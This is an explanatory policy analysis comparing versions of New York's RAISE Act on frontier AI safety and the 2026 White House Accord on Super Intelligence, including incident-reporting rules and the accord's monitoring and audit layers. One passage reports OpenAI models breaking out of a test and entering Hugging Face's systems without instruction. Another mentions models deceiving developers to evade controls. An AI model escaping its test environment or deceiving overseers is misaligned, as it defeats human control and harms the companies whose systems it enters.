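Hochul opened the talks by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had adopted that September. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she treated this as her best offer and that the legislators refused it. According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. The two sides eventually kept the California text as a base and added several points from the sponsors'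 bill.

### From the June bill to the March amendment

Both houses passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The amendment that carried out the December agreement is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The middle column below combines the sponsors' announcement of 19 December with reports by the press and lawyers from the following two weeks.

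| | Passed in June 2025 | Announced at signing, December 2025 | Enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | The same, counting affiliated companies; other frontier developers have lighter duties |
| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Dropped, according to the press; the sponsors' announcement did not mention it | None |
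| Safety plan | Publish and implement one; the attorney general may read it almost uncut | Publish and follow one that describes measures "in detail" | The same, plus a public report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
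| Supervision | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for | The same; the attorney general sues |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The amendment matches the announced agreement on all these points, and the legislature passed it as the sponsors introduced it. The substance changed earlier, in the negotiations between June and 19 December.

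The largest loss was the June bill's ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement. It also required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deployment. The amendment contains neither duty. Instead, a large developer must explain in its plan how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and must summarise the results when it releases one. A company that found a grave risk and released the model anyway would apparently comply, as long as it followed its own plan and reported the finding honestly.

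The June ban would also have covered models that a company used only internally, because the bill counted a developer's own use as deployment, except for training and testing. The amendment defines deployment as making a model available to someone else, but it adds a new requirement that large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all is still disputed.

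### Fewer incidents, the same deadline

The sponsors' clearest success was keeping the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California and in Hochul's proposal. They also kept the rule that the 72 hours start once a company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, even if it has not yet confirmed it. But far fewer events now count as incidents.

The June bill required a company to report the escape or theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under the amendment, theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other incidents must involve actual catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially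 increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. New York's rules did not yet apply, but under the June wording OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, because its controls had failed and the models had attacked a company without being told to. Under the March wording, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report because nobody was injured and exploiting a software flaw is not deception. The 24-hour rule would not have changed this, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger to life.

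### Who is covered, and what a breach costs

City & State expected the revenue test to exclude companies that attract large investments but earn little, and developers in countries such as China that tend to have lower revenue. MultiState thought both versions covered the most advanced developers. The two versions would, however, treat a hypothetical start-up differently if it earned $40 million a year and had spent $150 million of its investors' money training a model with 2 x 10^26 computing operations.

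Under the June bill, the start-up has every duty of a large developer, including the ban. Under the amendment, it is a "frontier developer" but not a large one. It must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety plan. The clause on fines covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine the start-up under it for hiding an incident. If the start-up then spends $6 million on computing to train a smaller model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation, only the June bill covers the smaller model.

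The amendment widens the law in one respect by dropping the June bill's cost test. Apart from distilled copies, the bill covered a model only if its training compute cost over $100 million, so some models would gradually have fallen outside the law as computing prices fell. The amendment keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It also lowers the number of deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic from 100 to more than 50.

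The amendment cut the fines by nine tenths. The June bill would also have let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but the amendment's clause on violations provides only for fines. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and an injunction against releasing a model would have cost far more.

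The amendment also reduced regulators' access to evidence. The earlier text would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show the attorney general the safety plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires. Developers may now redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe the kind of information they redact and keep the full version for five years, but the amendment does not require them to hand it over on request.

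The main addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which could make up for part of this loss. It may write rules, including on further reporting and on sending safety plans to the state. Large developers must register with it every two years, name their main owners and share its costs. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report on incidents.

The bill as introduced also required outside audits and protected employees who report risks. Legislators removed both safeguards in an amendment before the June vote, according to MultiState, so Hochul's later amendments did not cause their loss. Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most of the whistleblower protections, which California included in SB 53.

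### What the announcements left out

Hochul's approval memo described her agreement with the legislature as "certain clarifications" to a bill that would otherwise impose obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The amendment repeals the whole article and replaces it with a new one, so "clarifications" understates the change.

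The sponsors also chose a favourable baseline, California's law. Their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), credited the law with increasing fines to $3 million for repeat violations, which is more than California's $1 million but less than the $30 million in their own bill. The announcement also compared the other duties with California's, which made each look like a gain, and left out the ban.

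Some news reports made the law sound stricter than either version. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events their systems enable. Neither version gives victims a right to sue, and both let a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Under the amendment, the state can fine a large developer for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and departures from its own plan, but not for the damage itself.

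For a few weeks after Hochul signed the law, lawyers had to explain a text that was about to change. Alston & Bird told clients that nobody had yet released the final version. In January, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) said that its analysis followed the agreed changes and not the statute "as literally enacted". Berman and Oberfield expected the law to become enforceable 90 days after signing, as the signed text provided, while Bloomberg Government correctly gave the agreement's date of January 2027.

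The original RAISE Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after its signing, but Hochul did not sign the amendment postponing it until 27 March. On paper, the original act therefore seems to have been in force for eight days, including its ban and its $30 million fines. Companies probably didn't change their plans, because it was widely known by then that the legislature was about to amend the law.

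### Reasons for the change

In her memo, Hochul gave the lack of specificity as her reason, which applied most obviously to the ban. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had objected in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Under such a standard, a company cannot easily know in advance whether a one-in-a-million chance of helping a terrorist is acceptable. Supporters can answer that courts have long applied reasonableness tests to new technologies, and that lawmakers cannot write precise limits for risks that nobody can yet measure well.

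The other reason was consistency with California. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. This is a good argument for common definitions, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the revenue threshold is now identical to California's. It is a weaker argument against the ban, because a company could publish the plans that California requires and also refrain from releasing a model that is too dangerous.

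Pressure from Washington and the industry probably mattered too. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The sponsors said technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken the bill, and Berman and Oberfield also attribute Hochul's approach to lobbying by companies.

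Opinions of the final law depend on what it is compared with. Bores argued that it proved California's SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling the industry wanted. Berman and Oberfield concluded that it does not go substantively further than SB 53. On paper Bores is right, because New York's deadline is shorter and its new office can write rules. How much this matters in practice will depend on those rules. MultiState expects safety advocates to press next for the outside audits that neither state requires.

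### What six companies signed in Washington

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which brought back outside audits as a voluntary promise. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose parent company SpaceX appears in later documents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump posted the two-page accord, including a page for signatures, on his social network the same day.

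Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of control. First, they monitor their models, including for help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

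The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start" (*Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, The Hitavada, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

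### The dates and the missing standards

None of the four commitments originally had a deadline. A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

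| | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Added on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Monitor capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
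| Board committee | Receive the reports and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The December meeting made the promises more precise but no more binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories "committed" to having the standards in place but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

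The companies write the standards themselves. Under the September text, they meet to establish common standards, while the December statement refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could mean that each company writes its own. In that case, the most lenient of the six companies would have to meet only the standard it had set for itself. The task force agrees dates with the companies, but the published commitments do not give it the power to approve what they write. In the EU, the comparable job of explaining vague duties went to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in several public versions.

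As of early December 2026, the standards had not been published and may not have been written, so it was unclear how often a company must test a model, what result would require it to stop training, and how much an auditor may see. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will start work up to a month before the standards exist, so at first they will have little to audit against except the companies' own roadmaps. The board committees may hold their first compliance review on the day the standards are due.

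New York's law may give some of these promises legal force. From January 2027, a large developer must publish a safety plan that describes, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess both catastrophic risks and its precautions against them. If Anthropic or OpenAI includes its new auditor in that plan and then does not let the auditor work, the attorney general can seek a fine for breaking the plan. A cautious company lawyer might therefore describe the auditor's role in very general terms.

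### How much outsiders could see

The public could read New York's changes sooner than those to the AI Act. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, 18 days after the signing, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The AI Act's text leaked more than six weeks after the political deal and appeared officially after eight. New York's negotiations were as closed as a trilogue, but the June bill was already public, so the press could report what the sponsors had lost as soon as the talks ended. In Brussels, critics of the AI Act's rule on police footage are still arguing about what the negotiators agreed.

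New York bills normally mark new words and put deleted ones in brackets, but the amendment repealed the old article as a block, so the deleted duties do not appear in it. A legislator who read only the amendment would not have learned that the law had contained a ban.

Legislators in New York also had a vote on the changes alone, which MEPs seldom have, and could have kept the stricter law by rejecting the amendment. The Senate approved the amendment by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The vote is probably weak evidence of what senators thought of the ban. Hochul had signed the law because their leaders had promised to pass the changes, and a legislature that broke that promise could expect more vetoes.

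In Washington, by contrast, anyone could read the accord on the day it was signed, but the standards that will decide what it means are internal company documents, and the published commitments do not require the companies to release them. If a company loosened its minimum later in 2027, outsiders might never know. They would be more likely to find out if the standard were also part of the company's safety plan under New York's law, because a large developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.
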